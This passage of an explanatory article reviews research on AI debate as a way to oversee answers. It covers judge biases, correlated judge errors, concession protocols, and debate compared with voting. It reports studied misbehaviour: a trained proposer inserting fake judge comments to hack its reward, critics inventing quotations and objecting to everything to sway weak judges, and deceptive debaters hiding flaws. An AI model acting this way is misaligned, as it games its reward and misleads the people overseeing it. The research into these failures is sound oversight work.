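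Alice can also earn a small reward at the start if her answer matches a random draw, which picks "prime" with the probability Bob gave that claim and "not prime" otherwise. Because Bob gave "prime" a probability of 0, claiming it earns her nothing, whereas "not prime" would certainly have earned the reward. Telling the truth therefore earns her more than an obfuscated lie.

If Alice knew which interval held the factor, she could still profit by betting against the 90% there. The proof rules this out by letting Bob consult a copy of Alice and use more computation than she does, so he can work out whatever she can.

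### What the betting rules guarantee

The same rules can fail an honest Alice. Suppose the number is prime, and a dishonest Bob gives the main claim 0% and each of the ten subclaims 90%. He is completely wrong about the main claim, but his error is spread across the subclaims, so Alice can win only 0.1 points on any one of them. With 100 intervals and 99% on each, she could win only 0.01.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest argument to be *stable*. If each part is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with a probability of at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. If the conclusion depends on ten parts all being true, ρ is 10. The paper gives an example of a more stable argument, which claims that most studies support a drug when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ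 is 4 however many studies there are.

An honest Alice can then expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) if she splits the argument into d levels. With three levels, that is 1/256 for the drug claim, where ρ is 4, and 1/10,000 for an argument with a ρ of 10. A dishonest Alice's average reward is at most this amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a margin of error η. Bob has to keep η well below the honest reward, and the computation he needs grows with 1/η², so raising ρ from 4 to 10 multiplies that computation by about 1,500. The bound on his computation also contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims per split, which is about a billion when q is ten, so the theorem suits arguments that Alice can divide into a few parts at a time.

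The guarantee also requires that an honest Alice know the answers to all her subclaims, that the judge be right about the last small claim, and that training bring both debaters close to their best strategies. If Alice can't find a stable way to divide a true argument, she loses, and the person misses a right answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake because they can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one.

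The theorem is also about averages over many questions. In the round above, Alice lied and still came out ahead in nine cases out of ten. A developer can tell from Alice's average reward whether training has worked, but someone checking one answer with a single debate learns little from who won the bet.

The July 2026 version of the theory corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models under the protocol on long texts with checkable answers, which they describe as the first complete test of the protocol. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory but still report what their subtitle calls "incentive misalignment".

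Without running the full procedure, a person can ask a second model how likely each step of an argument is to be right, instead of asking it to find the flaw. If an argument has 20 steps, each with a 97% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is only 54%. Such estimates need testing on labelled arguments before anyone relies on them.

### A flaw that the judge can't confirm

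A wrong argument can win even after the critic finds its flaw if the judge can't settle the point in dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate about a change to a program in which the critic disputes one function, then one step in it, and finally whether the library on the production computers matches its documentation. A human judge can look up the installed version without understanding the program, but if she has no access to those computers, she has only the two models' conflicting claims to go on.

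Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied finding an error separately from convincing a judge of it. They used the answer key to train a critic on finished solutions to mathematics problems. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for leading a weaker model, the judge, to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its initial verdict too rarely. The two rewards aren't directly comparable, but the critic evidently could recognize errors and struggled to use that ability to guide the judge.

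The rules made the critic's task harder because the judge had to rule on the final answer, and a faulty step doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. Bad working can end in the right number. A judge who accepted the objection still had to work out the right answer. An objection is better if it bears directly on the answer. If the problem is an equation, for example, the critic can substitute the proposed solution and show that the two sides aren't equal.

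A judge who can't check objections can't tell true ones from false ones. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's extended reasoning and limited its written verdicts to fewer than 50 words. During training, the critic learned to invent quotations and falsely claim that the other model had misread the problem, and these bluffs easily swayed the judge. Elasky and colleagues say that a judge must treat the critic's position as a claim to verify, but this judge could do little checking. Anyone who arranges a debate should therefore ask for objections they can check themselves, such as an input that makes a program fail or a quotation with its page number.

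### When presentation counts for more than evidence

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether style can change a verdict when the facts stay the same. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side spoke three times, to describe the scene, make its case and reply. The models could interpret the facts of the story but not invent new ones.

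The researchers then rewrote one side's case and reply to exploit one of four weaknesses in human judgement: giving too much weight to whatever comes first, preferring longer arguments, overlooking fallacies, and trusting jargon. A debater using jargon might call muddy boots "forensically significant soil transfer". Half of the rewrites helped the side accusing the culprit and half the side accusing the innocent suspect, so the researchers could separate the effect of style from the effect of being right. The final set had 64 manipulated debates and four originals.

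Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect, with a small bonus for choosing correctly. Compared with a plain speech, a manipulated one moved verdicts toward its side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), enough to raise a side's share from 50% to about 59%. The estimates for the four styles of manipulation ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own.

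The average may be somewhat high because Liu and colleagues first tried the debates on six models and kept a rewrite only if it moved at least one model toward the manipulated side and none away from it. The longer speeches also included an extra supporting reason, which a sensible reader might give some weight. But nobody tailored the speeches to individual readers, and doing so could have made them more effective.

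Speaking order seems to have mattered more than the truth. Readers were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so they chose the first speaker almost as often when it was wrong (59%) as when it was right (63%). Each of the four stories used only one speaking order, so the first speakers may simply have had stronger cases. Still, Carro and colleagues worried about an advantage for the second speaker, so it is safest to run a debate in both orders and distrust a verdict that changes with the order.

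People who could identify the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. A warning might therefore help, but participants answered the questions about bias after giving their verdicts, and rejecting a side may have made it look more biased to them. Among those who explained their choice, people who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. A judge might do better by listing the evidence for each side before considering how well either argued, although Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

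Models that act as judges have similar weaknesses, though stronger models have them to a lesser degree. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested judges on LLMBar, where they pick the better of two responses to an instruction. Swapping the order of the responses changed the verdicts of Qwen3-1.7B in 32% of cases and those of much stronger MiniMax models in 12% to 15%. A measure of bias toward responses with meaningless padding was 0.55 for the Qwen model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

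### Errors that a debater can aim for

A judge who makes the same mistake every time is more dangerous than one who errs at random. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) show theoretically that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win.

If a judge is right about 99% of small claims, the judge will get about ten wrong in a long argument that contains 1,000 of them. The judge would be right 99% of the time if the debate ended at a random claim, but the debaters influence where it ends. A dishonest critic attacking a true argument needs to find only one of the ten claims the judge gets wrong. The judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how the debate will end.

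Voudouris and colleagues suggest using juries of different judges as a defence. Suppose three judges each misjudge 1% of claims, and their errors are unrelated. A majority would misjudge about 0.03% of claims, so in an argument with 1,000 claims, the jury would get an average of 0.3 wrong, compared with ten for a single judge. A longer argument would still give a dishonest debater more chances to fool the jury.

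Three copies of one model would offer far less protection. In the LLMBar experiments, the errors of identical Qwen3 judges had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, and those of identical MiniMax judges 0.66 to 0.71. Predictions of these juries' accuracy were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points when they assumed independent errors, but by only 0.8 points when they allowed for the correlation. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. Debate among the judges may not help either. Laddha and colleagues found that no debating group of their small judges beat its strongest member working alone.

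In experiments by Carro and colleagues, discussion helped mixed panels of seven judges drawn from a pool of five models. Judges in the minority gave up a right answer in 11.1% of cases and a wrong one in 27.8%. The researchers didn't test simple votes by mixed panels, though. Their debaters also argued for assigned statements, so the experiment didn't measure how judges perform against a debater that searches for claims on which they would fail.

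### What models learn when the judge's verdict is the reward

Liu and colleagues told their models to use manipulative styles. A model trained to win debates could discover such styles without being told to, because training reinforces whatever wins. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* therefore proposed judging a debate's design by how accurate the most persuasive answer is.

Two studies from 2024 had encouraging results for debate, but both used questions from QuALITY, the reading test on which debate had already worked best. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive, and people judged better than models in every format. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael were the first to report a gain from training the debaters.

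Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems that the judge could read in full. The model played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticized her solution. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not trained during the experiment and gave eight separate verdicts. If six of the eight favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. In the baseline, *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, the judge scored Alice's solution without a critic. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results, except in a third arrangement that rewarded Alice directly for correct answers.

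Training against the judge alone led to *reward hacking*, where a model raises its reward without getting better at the task. Alice's reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell. Alice learned to add comments written as if by the judge or Bob. These appeared in about 90% of Alice's solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

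With a critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their test overstates the certainty of the two-point gain, because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The stability matters more than the gain, because a developer without labels would not know when to stop training the baseline. A developer with a labelled sample could stop it at its peak, as Shafayat and colleagues recommend for training on votes, and finish only two points lower.

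Training on the reward led both models to ignore their instructions. When the prompt told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned to solve the problems anyway. Bob learned to ignore a prompt that told him to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Some of his objections identified steps that Alice had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

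Bob could also exploit the judge's preference for length. In early experiments without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think critics will usually learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Letting Alice reply to Bob's bluffs made the weakened judge's verdicts more reliable. Replies had added nothing in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, who didn't train their debaters.

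In *Research update*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition mathematics without such restrictions, using the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Debate raised the proposer's accuracy more than consultancy did, but less than training with the answer key. In the longer debates, however, the judge became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions.

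The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In some debates, it first said that the solution appeared correct and then attacked it in the final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues blame the debate rules, which always rewarded the critic for a rejection and always let it speak last. They suggest penalizing baseless objections or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. The published curves come from a single training run per arrangement, and the researchers had refined the debate prompts more than the consultancy prompts.

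These results are compatible with those of Kenton and colleagues, who saw the same kind of exploitation before they limited the critic's words. In both studies, debate improved the model that proposes answers, which is the purpose of the training. But this doesn't make the critic a good check on a new answer, because a critic that objects to everything gives the user no information.

Sampling many answers and keeping the one a judge model rates highest creates a milder version of the same pressure, without any training. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with up to 20 answers to each of ten programming questions. As the number of answers rose, the selected answers convinced the judge more often but were correct less often. When the judge also read a critique, accuracy rose instead, and it rose further when the proposer could reply.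 Ten questions are too few to measure the size of these effects, but anyone who selects answers this way should let the judge read a critique of each one before choosing.

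## When the two sides never agree

Some debates end with the sides still defending different answers, even when neither has misled the judge. The right response to a stalemate depends on its cause, which is often clear from the transcript.

### Why debates get stuck

Sometimes the rules don't allow either side to concede. Suppose one model must defend Sydney as the capital of Australia and another must defend Canberra. By the third round, the first model has admitted that parliament sits in Canberra but still concludes that Sydney is the capital because it is the largest city. More rounds can't produce agreement, so a person checking the answer can instead ask each model in a new conversation, without assigning it a side, which answer it would give.

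In other debates, one side keeps repeating itself. One model gives £1,200 as the cost of borrowing £10,000 for two years at 6% compound interest. The other replies that the second year's interest applies to £10,600, so the total is £1,236. The first model repeats its figure twice without mentioning the second year. The person should then stop the debate and either ask the first model to answer that objection or do the sum themselves.

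The sides may also disagree about a fact that neither can check. For example, a pharmacist might ask whether a dose is safe for an 81-year-old. One model answers yes, because the patient's notes mention no kidney disease. The other recommends halving the dose, because kidney function often declines with age and the notes record no kidney test. Both are right about the notes, and only a blood test can settle the question.

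Finally, the question may have no single right answer. Suppose two models agree about two students' marks and incomes, but one would give a scholarship to the student with better marks and the other to the student with less money. The person has to decide what the scholarship is for. Chudziak (2026) argues that disagreement on such questions may reflect real uncertainty about values rather than a mistake by one of the models. Forcing a consensus would hide this uncertainty. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues similarly warn in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* that consensus is a poor measure of success in debates about policy or city planning, because it can come from flattery or from one model dominating the rest.

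A failure to agree is only weak evidence that a question is hard, because some stalemates have little to do with the question. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of language models had to settle on a number, and no model had a reason to prefer one number to another. They still couldn't agree reliably, and larger groups did worse. Most failures were timeouts or stalled discussions.

Answers can also keep changing without settling. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted records of group discussions by what had gone wrong. Of the 2,677 records with a flawed group decision, 834 had answers that kept switching or splitting, and 1,913 had models that agreed too early. Some records showed both. In 153 records, the models seemed to agree but had never resolved their dispute.

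### Four moves and three endings

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a procedure that lets either side concede. Two models, called consultants, start with different answers. In each round, both list the points on which they disagree and say who has the stronger argument on each. Each then keeps its own answer or adopts the other's. The aim is to find the *crux*, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends. The discussion stops when the consultants agree or after five rounds, and a judge gives the final answer.

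If one of the two answers is right, each consultant has two possible moves in a round, depending on which answer it holds. The names in quotation marks come from the researchers.

| | Keeps its answer | Adopts the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the right answer | "Persistence" | Loss ("overthinking") |
| Holds the wrong answer | "Stubbornness" | Recovery |

If only the consultant with the wrong answer switches, the discussion ends in agreement on the right answer. If only the consultant with the right answer switches, they agree on the wrong one. If neither switches, or if both do and so swap answers, they still disagree. A discussion that reaches the round limit with the consultants still disagreeing is a stalemate.

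In one example, the consultants swapped answers twice before agreeing. They had to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each once, and identify the correct intermediate result. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24, and GPT-4o chose 6. In the first round, each rated the other's argument stronger, so they swapped answers. In the second, they swapped back. In the third, GPT-4o switched to 3/7 again while Claude kept it, noting that GPT-4o's calculation, 3 × 7 + 3, had left out a seven. If Claude had also switched, they would still have disagreed.

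Standard debate has only one possible ending, because both sides must keep their positions. The judge then has to choose. Suppose a judge has no skill on the question, so nothing in the arguments helps her tell right from wrong. She picks the first speaker with probability s, and the order is random, so the right answer comes first half the time. Her probability of being right is

½s + ½(1 − s) = ½,

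whatever her preference for the first speaker. Jiang and colleagues assume this value of one half for a judge with no ability. A judge can do worse than that if the wrong side tends to argue more convincingly.

A short calculation shows when concessions help. Let T be the share of discussions that end in agreement on the truth, E the share that end in agreement on an error, and S the share that end in a stalemate. Let q be the probability that the judge picks the right side when the consultants disagree. If she accepts every agreed answer, she is right with probability T + qS, compared with q in a standard debate. Since the three shares add up to 1, concessions improve her accuracy only if

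T / (T + E) > q.

Accepting agreed answers improves accuracy only if they are right more often than the judge would be after a debate. If the judge does no better than chance, the consultants only need to agree on the truth more often than on an error. If the judge picks the right side 75% of the time, more than 75% of the agreed answers must be right.

### What happened when the sides could concede

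Jiang and colleagues tested this on expert-level multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They kept 620 cases in which exactly one of two consultants had given the right answer. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were right only about 20% of the time without help. The table also includes a comparison in which both consultants argued without reading each other's arguments.

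| Consultants | Stronger consultant alone | Separate arguments | Standard debate | Concessions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Average | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Judges did 12.9 points better on average when the consultants could concede than after a standard debate, but most of that gain came from the GLM and Kimi pair. With GPT-4o and Claude, the judges would have done even better by reading separate arguments. On average, a person who knew which consultant was stronger would also have been right slightly more often by accepting its answer without any discussion.

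The researchers then balanced the questions so that each consultant was right on about half of them, so always trusting one of them would work no better than a coin toss. Over the 12 combinations of judge, test and consultants, accuracy averaged about 59% with concessions and 42% after debate. The discussions therefore contributed something beyond a preference for the stronger model. The debate figure is below one half, so the judges weren't just guessing between the two sides.

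Because the models made concessions, they almost always ended up agreeing. GPT-4o and Claude still disagreed at the end on two of 367 questions, and GLM and Kimi on 10 of 252, in the runs that GPT-4o-mini judged. But the models often agreed on a wrong answer. The judge's accuracy and how often it accepted agreed answers imply that this happened on about 40% of the questions for GPT-4o and Claude, and on 28% to 32% for GLM and Kimi. The judge did little to prevent these errors, since it rejected only two of the 607 agreed answers.

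This is a serious problem for someone without an answer key. Before the discussion, the consultants' disagreement marked every one of these questions as doubtful. Afterwards, the consultants agreed on nearly all of them, but a third or more of the agreed answers were still wrong.

Two consultants can also reach a high rate of agreement by chance. If each tossed a coin in every round to decide whether to switch answers, they would have a 50% chance of agreeing each time and a 97% chance of agreeing within five rounds, but half of their agreed answers would be wrong. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes stable agreement from coincidental agreement, which may disappear if the models keep reasoning.

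The published counts of moves show how selective each consultant was about switching:

| Consultant | Switched when wrong | Switched when right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% |
| GLM-4.6 | 69% | 59% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 27% |

GPT-4o gave up right answers almost as readily as wrong ones, so its concessions were almost no evidence that the answer it dropped was wrong. Only Kimi was clearly more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one, which may be why the pair that included it did better.

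Jiang and colleagues emphasize a different explanation, that discussions reach the truth when the consultants' stated confidence is reliable. They converted "high", "medium" and "low" confidence to 75%, 50% and 25%, and graded these figures with the Brier score, where lower is better. GLM scored 0.068 when it moved to the right answer and 0.549 when it moved to the wrong one. A model that always reported high confidence would score 0.0625 and 0.5625, so GLM must have reported high confidence in nearly all of these moves, which means its confidence didn't help distinguish the right moves from the wrong ones.

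The gain also depended on the judge. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, the researchers added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the judges by their accuracy without help. Allowing concessions raised accuracy by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judge but lowered it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger ones. This fits the condition above, since only about 60% of the pair's agreed answers were right, and a good judge can do better by hearing both sides. But the ranking is shaky, because it was made separately for each test, and on GPQA the scores of GPT-4o-mini and Gemma differed by only two questions out of 126.

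The experiment had only 12 stalemates, so it provides almost no evidence on whether isolating the crux helps a judge decide when the consultants still disagree. It also used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at recognizing which arguments they should concede.

### Cooperating without having to agree

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* attributes debate's failures to the goals that debate procedures give the models. In competitive debate, each side benefits from convincing the judge, whether or not its answer is right. If both sides can argue equally well for a true claim and a false one, their arguments don't help the judge tell which is true. The best judge would then ignore the arguments and do as well as without a debate, while a gullible judge would do worse.

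This argument assumes that debaters can make any claim without penalty and that the judge can't check their claims. Competitive debate can still help a judge who verifies claims, as in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues.

Models that seek consensus fail differently, by dropping useful objections. Suppose one model notices that a maths problem doesn't meet one of the teacher's requirements, but the other says it looks fine and the first gives way. A judge who sees only the agreed verdict never learns of the unmet requirement. Removing disagreements adds no information, and loses some whenever an objection was relevant.

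The researchers' alternative, ColMAD, keeps the disagreement but asks the two models to help the judge. If their first answers match, the procedure accepts that answer without a debate. Otherwise, each model defends its answer for a fixed number of rounds, but must also

- look for evidence that the other has missed and acknowledge its strongest correct point;
- quote the task, with a program checking that each quotation matches the text exactly;
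- name one way its own argument could be wrong and state its confidence.

A separate judge then reads the whole exchange, so the models never have to agree.

In the tests, debaters had to detect errors in ReaLMistake, a set of answers by older models. The conference abstract reports gains of up to 10 percentage points over earlier debate procedures. A fuller comparison used four pairings drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral Small, with ten runs for each. ColMAD beat competitive debate by 12 to 37 points but consensus-seeking debate by only 0.6 to 2.6. When GPT-4o-mini worked with the much weaker Mistral and also served as judge, ColMAD scored 79.4, slightly below the 81.0 that GPT-4o-mini scored alone.

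These are F2 scores, which give more weight to catching errors than to avoiding false alarms:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R),

where P is the share of reported errors that are real and R is the share of real errors that the method reports. About 62% of the GPT-4 answers in the test contained errors. A rule that called every answer wrong would have a P of about 0.62 and an R of 1, and so an F2 score of about 89 on a 100-point scale. ColMAD's best average over the ten runs was 83.5. Much of its lead over competitive debate may therefore come from a greater readiness to report errors, which is useful for screening but doesn't show that the judge understood the dispute better.

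Other results support the idea more directly. For disputed answers, an independent rater found that ColMAD's transcripts had the largest share of supported claims and competitive debates had the largest share of contradicted claims. In consensus-seeking debates, whether a side prevailed had little to do with whether it was right. Competitive debate also got worse with more rounds, while ColMAD's scores stayed about the same.

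### If one side is dishonest

Both procedures rely on participants being honest. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a dishonest model would be a similar problem for standard debate. In ColMAD, the request for possible flaws is meant to approximate honesty, but a deceptive model can name a trivial flaw and hide the serious one.

The risk may be greater when the sides can concede. Suppose an honest model starts with the right answer but abandons it in 27% of rounds, as Kimi did, while its dishonest opponent never changes its answer. If that rate stayed the same, the honest model would still hold the right answer after five rounds only about 21% of the time. In the other cases, the judge would see both models agree on the dishonest model's wrong answer. In standard debate, the judge would at least still see the honest model's objection.

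Jiang and colleagues varied the consultants' behaviour on GPQA. The judge's accuracy barely changed when they told one consultant to seek agreement or to resist it, or when they chose its most persuasive argument from several. But they didn't tell any consultant to deliberately defend a false answer, so the tests don't address deception.

Someone who suspects dishonesty should therefore rely only on claims they can check without trusting either model, and not judge an answer by whether the models agree.

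### Stopping and settling the disputed step

Whoever runs the debate should choose the number of rounds before it starts. Two or three are usually enough for each side to make its case and answer the main objection. After that, the models mostly repeat themselves or copy each other. A fixed limit also prevents the person from continuing until the models happen to agree, since even models choosing at random between two answers would soon agree.

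A limit alone doesn't solve the problem. In an example from *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026), two models read a patient's notes, decide separately whether the patient has sepsis, and then exchange their reasoning until they agree or reach the limit. The user receives a final verdict either way, but a doctor would also need to know whether the models agreed, since a verdict they never agreed on calls for another examination.

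When the debate stops, the person should write down the step in dispute. "The models disagree about the dose" is too broad to check, but "they disagree about whether the patient's kidneys work normally" can be checked with a test. Asking each model separately what result would change its answer also helps. If the model recommending the full dose would still recommend it even if the test showed poor kidney function, the test won't resolve the disagreement, and the person has to look for another disputed step.

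The person should then check that step outside the debate, by doing the calculation, running the program, finding the document or asking someone who knows. In the puzzle about making 24, counting the sevens in GPT-4o's sum would have settled the matter in seconds. Another model can help if the person gives it only the disputed step, without the debate, so that its answer is an independent sample. That won't work for facts that no model has, such as the patient's test results. If the dispute is about values, the person should state which consideration matters most and ask again.

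The judge will still be unable to assess some steps, including those in an obfuscated argument, where nobody can locate the flaw. The question should then be reported as unresolved, as it would be after a tied vote, along with both answers, the disputed step and the evidence that would settle it. If the judge picked a side anyway, the verdict would be right about half the time, but anyone who saw only the verdict would take it for an informed decision.

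If the person has to act anyway, they can compare how much harm each mistake would do. The pharmacist can hold the prescription and call the doctor if a short delay is safe. If it isn't, she should tell the doctor that the dose is still in doubt, so that the doctor can weigh the risk of giving too much against that of giving too little.

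## Choosing a check for a given question, and combining checks

If an answer can be tested directly, such as by running a program or finding a document, that test should come first. A person who uses such a test to settle a deadlocked debate could often have run it before the debate began. A direct test also usually takes less work than a debate and doesn't depend on the models' judgment.

### The order of checks

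A person can easily test a program by running it, a quotation by finding it in its source, and a solution to an equation by substituting it back in. But passing a test doesn't rule out errors the test doesn't cover. A program that passes ten tests may fail an eleventh, and a genuine quotation may not support the claim it accompanies.

A test can also show whether a debate is necessary. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) describes a system for optimization problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery route. Two teams of models write solutions separately, and the system runs both. A debate starts only if one solution fails or the two give different values. If both teams misread the problem in the same way, the values match and the error goes unnoticed.

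If no direct test exists, the next step is to draw independent samples, before any model sees another's answer. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, measured how debate affects disagreement. Seven models from seven companies judged whether programs were correct, first alone and then over three rounds of debate. On the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, the majority was wrong 24 times before the debate, and the judges disagreed in 16 of those cases. After three rounds the majority was wrong 22 times, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous. Checking only the split votes would have caught two thirds of the majority's errors before the debate and none afterwards.

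Most of the disagreement disappeared in a single round, when the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%. Persuasion explains little of this, because Shu got about 80% of the rise, on a slightly smaller set of programs, by asking each judge to take a second look without seeing the other verdicts. Even asking judges to check their answers again can therefore remove disagreement that would have been a useful warning.

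Letting agents read each other's answers can make them more likely to agree on a wrong one. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports that when the initial majority was wrong, debates among Qwen or Llama agents ended in unanimous agreement on that wrong answer 76% of the time. Without communication, this happened 54% of the time with Qwen and 43% with Llama.

Shu also replaced one judge's vote with a direct test, which ran each program on a fifth of its test cases. One vote can change a majority of seven only when the split is four to three, so the test could correct the majority on two programs before the debate and on none afterwards. A failed test should have overruled the judges, because in this experiment a program that failed any test case was wrong by definition. A pass was weaker evidence, because the program could still fail one of the remaining cases.

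How far the samples agree can guide the next step. If they all agree and a mistake would do little harm, the person can accept the answer. If a mistake would be serious, asking a different model makes more sense than resampling one that will probably give the same answer again. If the samples disagree, the person should read them, because the question may be ambiguous. If the question is clear, a critic that has passed a test on labelled questions can look for the error. A person should handle any cases that are still unresolved.

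| Step | When the cost of a mistake is | Cost of the step | Suitable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the answer directly | Any | Often no model calls | Code, calculations, quotations, facts with a source |
| Draw two more independent samples | More than trivial | Two calls | Short answers that are easy to compare |
| Accept a unanimous answer | Low, or audits have found few errors | None | Questions like those already audited |
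| Ask a different model | Moderate | One to three calls | Facts the first model may not know |
| Call a critic | Moderate to high | One call, plus the judge's work | Code, proofs and arguments with checkable steps |
| Pass the question to a person | High | Someone's time | Disputes about values, missing facts, anything still unresolved |

### What debate adds for its cost

The table omits multi-agent debate because a vote usually does as well with less computation. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared the two on 23 open-weight models. Both methods used nine answers per question, from three agents answering three times each in the debates and from nine independent samples in the vote. Averaged over four tests, a single answer was right 80.4% of the time, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. The only significant difference between debate and voting was on CommonsenseQA,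 where the vote led by 2.3 points.

The debates took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens. The models wrote about the same amount under both methods, so nearly all the extra tokens came from agents reading one another's answers.

Debate scored 1.8 points below voting until Ferreira and colleagues found that some transcripts had exceeded the models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Once this was corrected, the two methods tied. Anyone comparing them should check that the agents could read the whole debate.

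Debate can also be more accurate than voting when both use the same number of calls. In *MADIAVE* (2025), GPT-4o inferred product attributes that the available information implied but didn't state. Two agents debating for five rounds were right 87.9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a vote of ten samples and 85.7% for a single answer. The debates took longer, so whether the 1.2-point gain over voting justifies them depends on how quickly someone needs the answers.

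Never debating also means missing some corrections. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, looked back at 6,525 debates on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, each among three copies of an open-weight model. Always keeping the initial majority would have avoided 251 losses but given up 804 recoveries. This comparison favours debate, because each group wrote 12 answers and the initial vote counted only three. A vote over 12 independent answers might have made some of the same corrections.

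In a follow-up, reasoning models also changed answers in both directions. On 2,000 questions, groups running gpt-oss-20b at medium reasoning effort abandoned a correct majority answer in 33 of 1,491 cases and corrected a wrong one in 49 of 402. Ideally, a person would hold a debate only when it would correct a wrong answer.

### Debating only when three samples all differ

In May 2026, *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi) tested a simple version of this idea on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B. The test used 300 questions from MuSiQue, which require combining facts from several passages.

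Each method had a limit of 960 output tokens per question. The vote used three samples of up to 320 tokens each. The debate took seven calls: two agents each gave an answer, a rebuttal and a closing statement, and then a moderator decided. The selective method drew three samples and held a debate only if all three answers differed (a vote entropy of 1.58 bits). Otherwise it kept the majority answer.

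| Method | Llama accuracy | Llama calls per question | Ministral accuracy | Ministral calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 39.7% | 1 | 48.3% | 1 |
| Vote of three | 40.3% | 3 | 49.0% | 3 |
| Debate on every question | 43.7% | 7 | 47.0% | 7 |
| Debate only when all three differ | 45.0% | about 4.75 | 50.7% | about 5.2 |

With Llama, about a quarter of the questions went to debate, so the selective method averaged 3 + 7/4 = 4.75 calls per question. Hu and colleagues assume 3.6 calls in their cost estimate, which doesn't match their counts. At their prices, 10,000 questions a day would cost about $21 with selective debate, rather than the $16 they estimate, compared with about $13 for voting and $32 for debating every question.

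The methods had the same output limit but used very different amounts of it. Llama wrote a median of 26 tokens per question for a vote and 518 for a debate. Reading used more tokens than writing, because every call included about 2,000 tokens of passages.

Selective debate had the highest accuracy for both models, but its lead over the next best method was not statistically significant. For Llama, the lead over debating every question was 1.3 points, or four questions, with a 95% interval from −3.7 to 5.3. For Ministral, the lead over voting was 1.7 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 4.0. A test combining the two models was not significant either (p = 0.22).

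The evidence that debate improves on voting is stronger for Llama than for Ministral. On the 74 questions where Llama's samples all differed, debate corrected 16 answers that voting got wrong and spoiled two that voting got right, a difference that chance would rarely produce. With Ministral, debate corrected 14 and spoiled nine, which could easily be due to chance.

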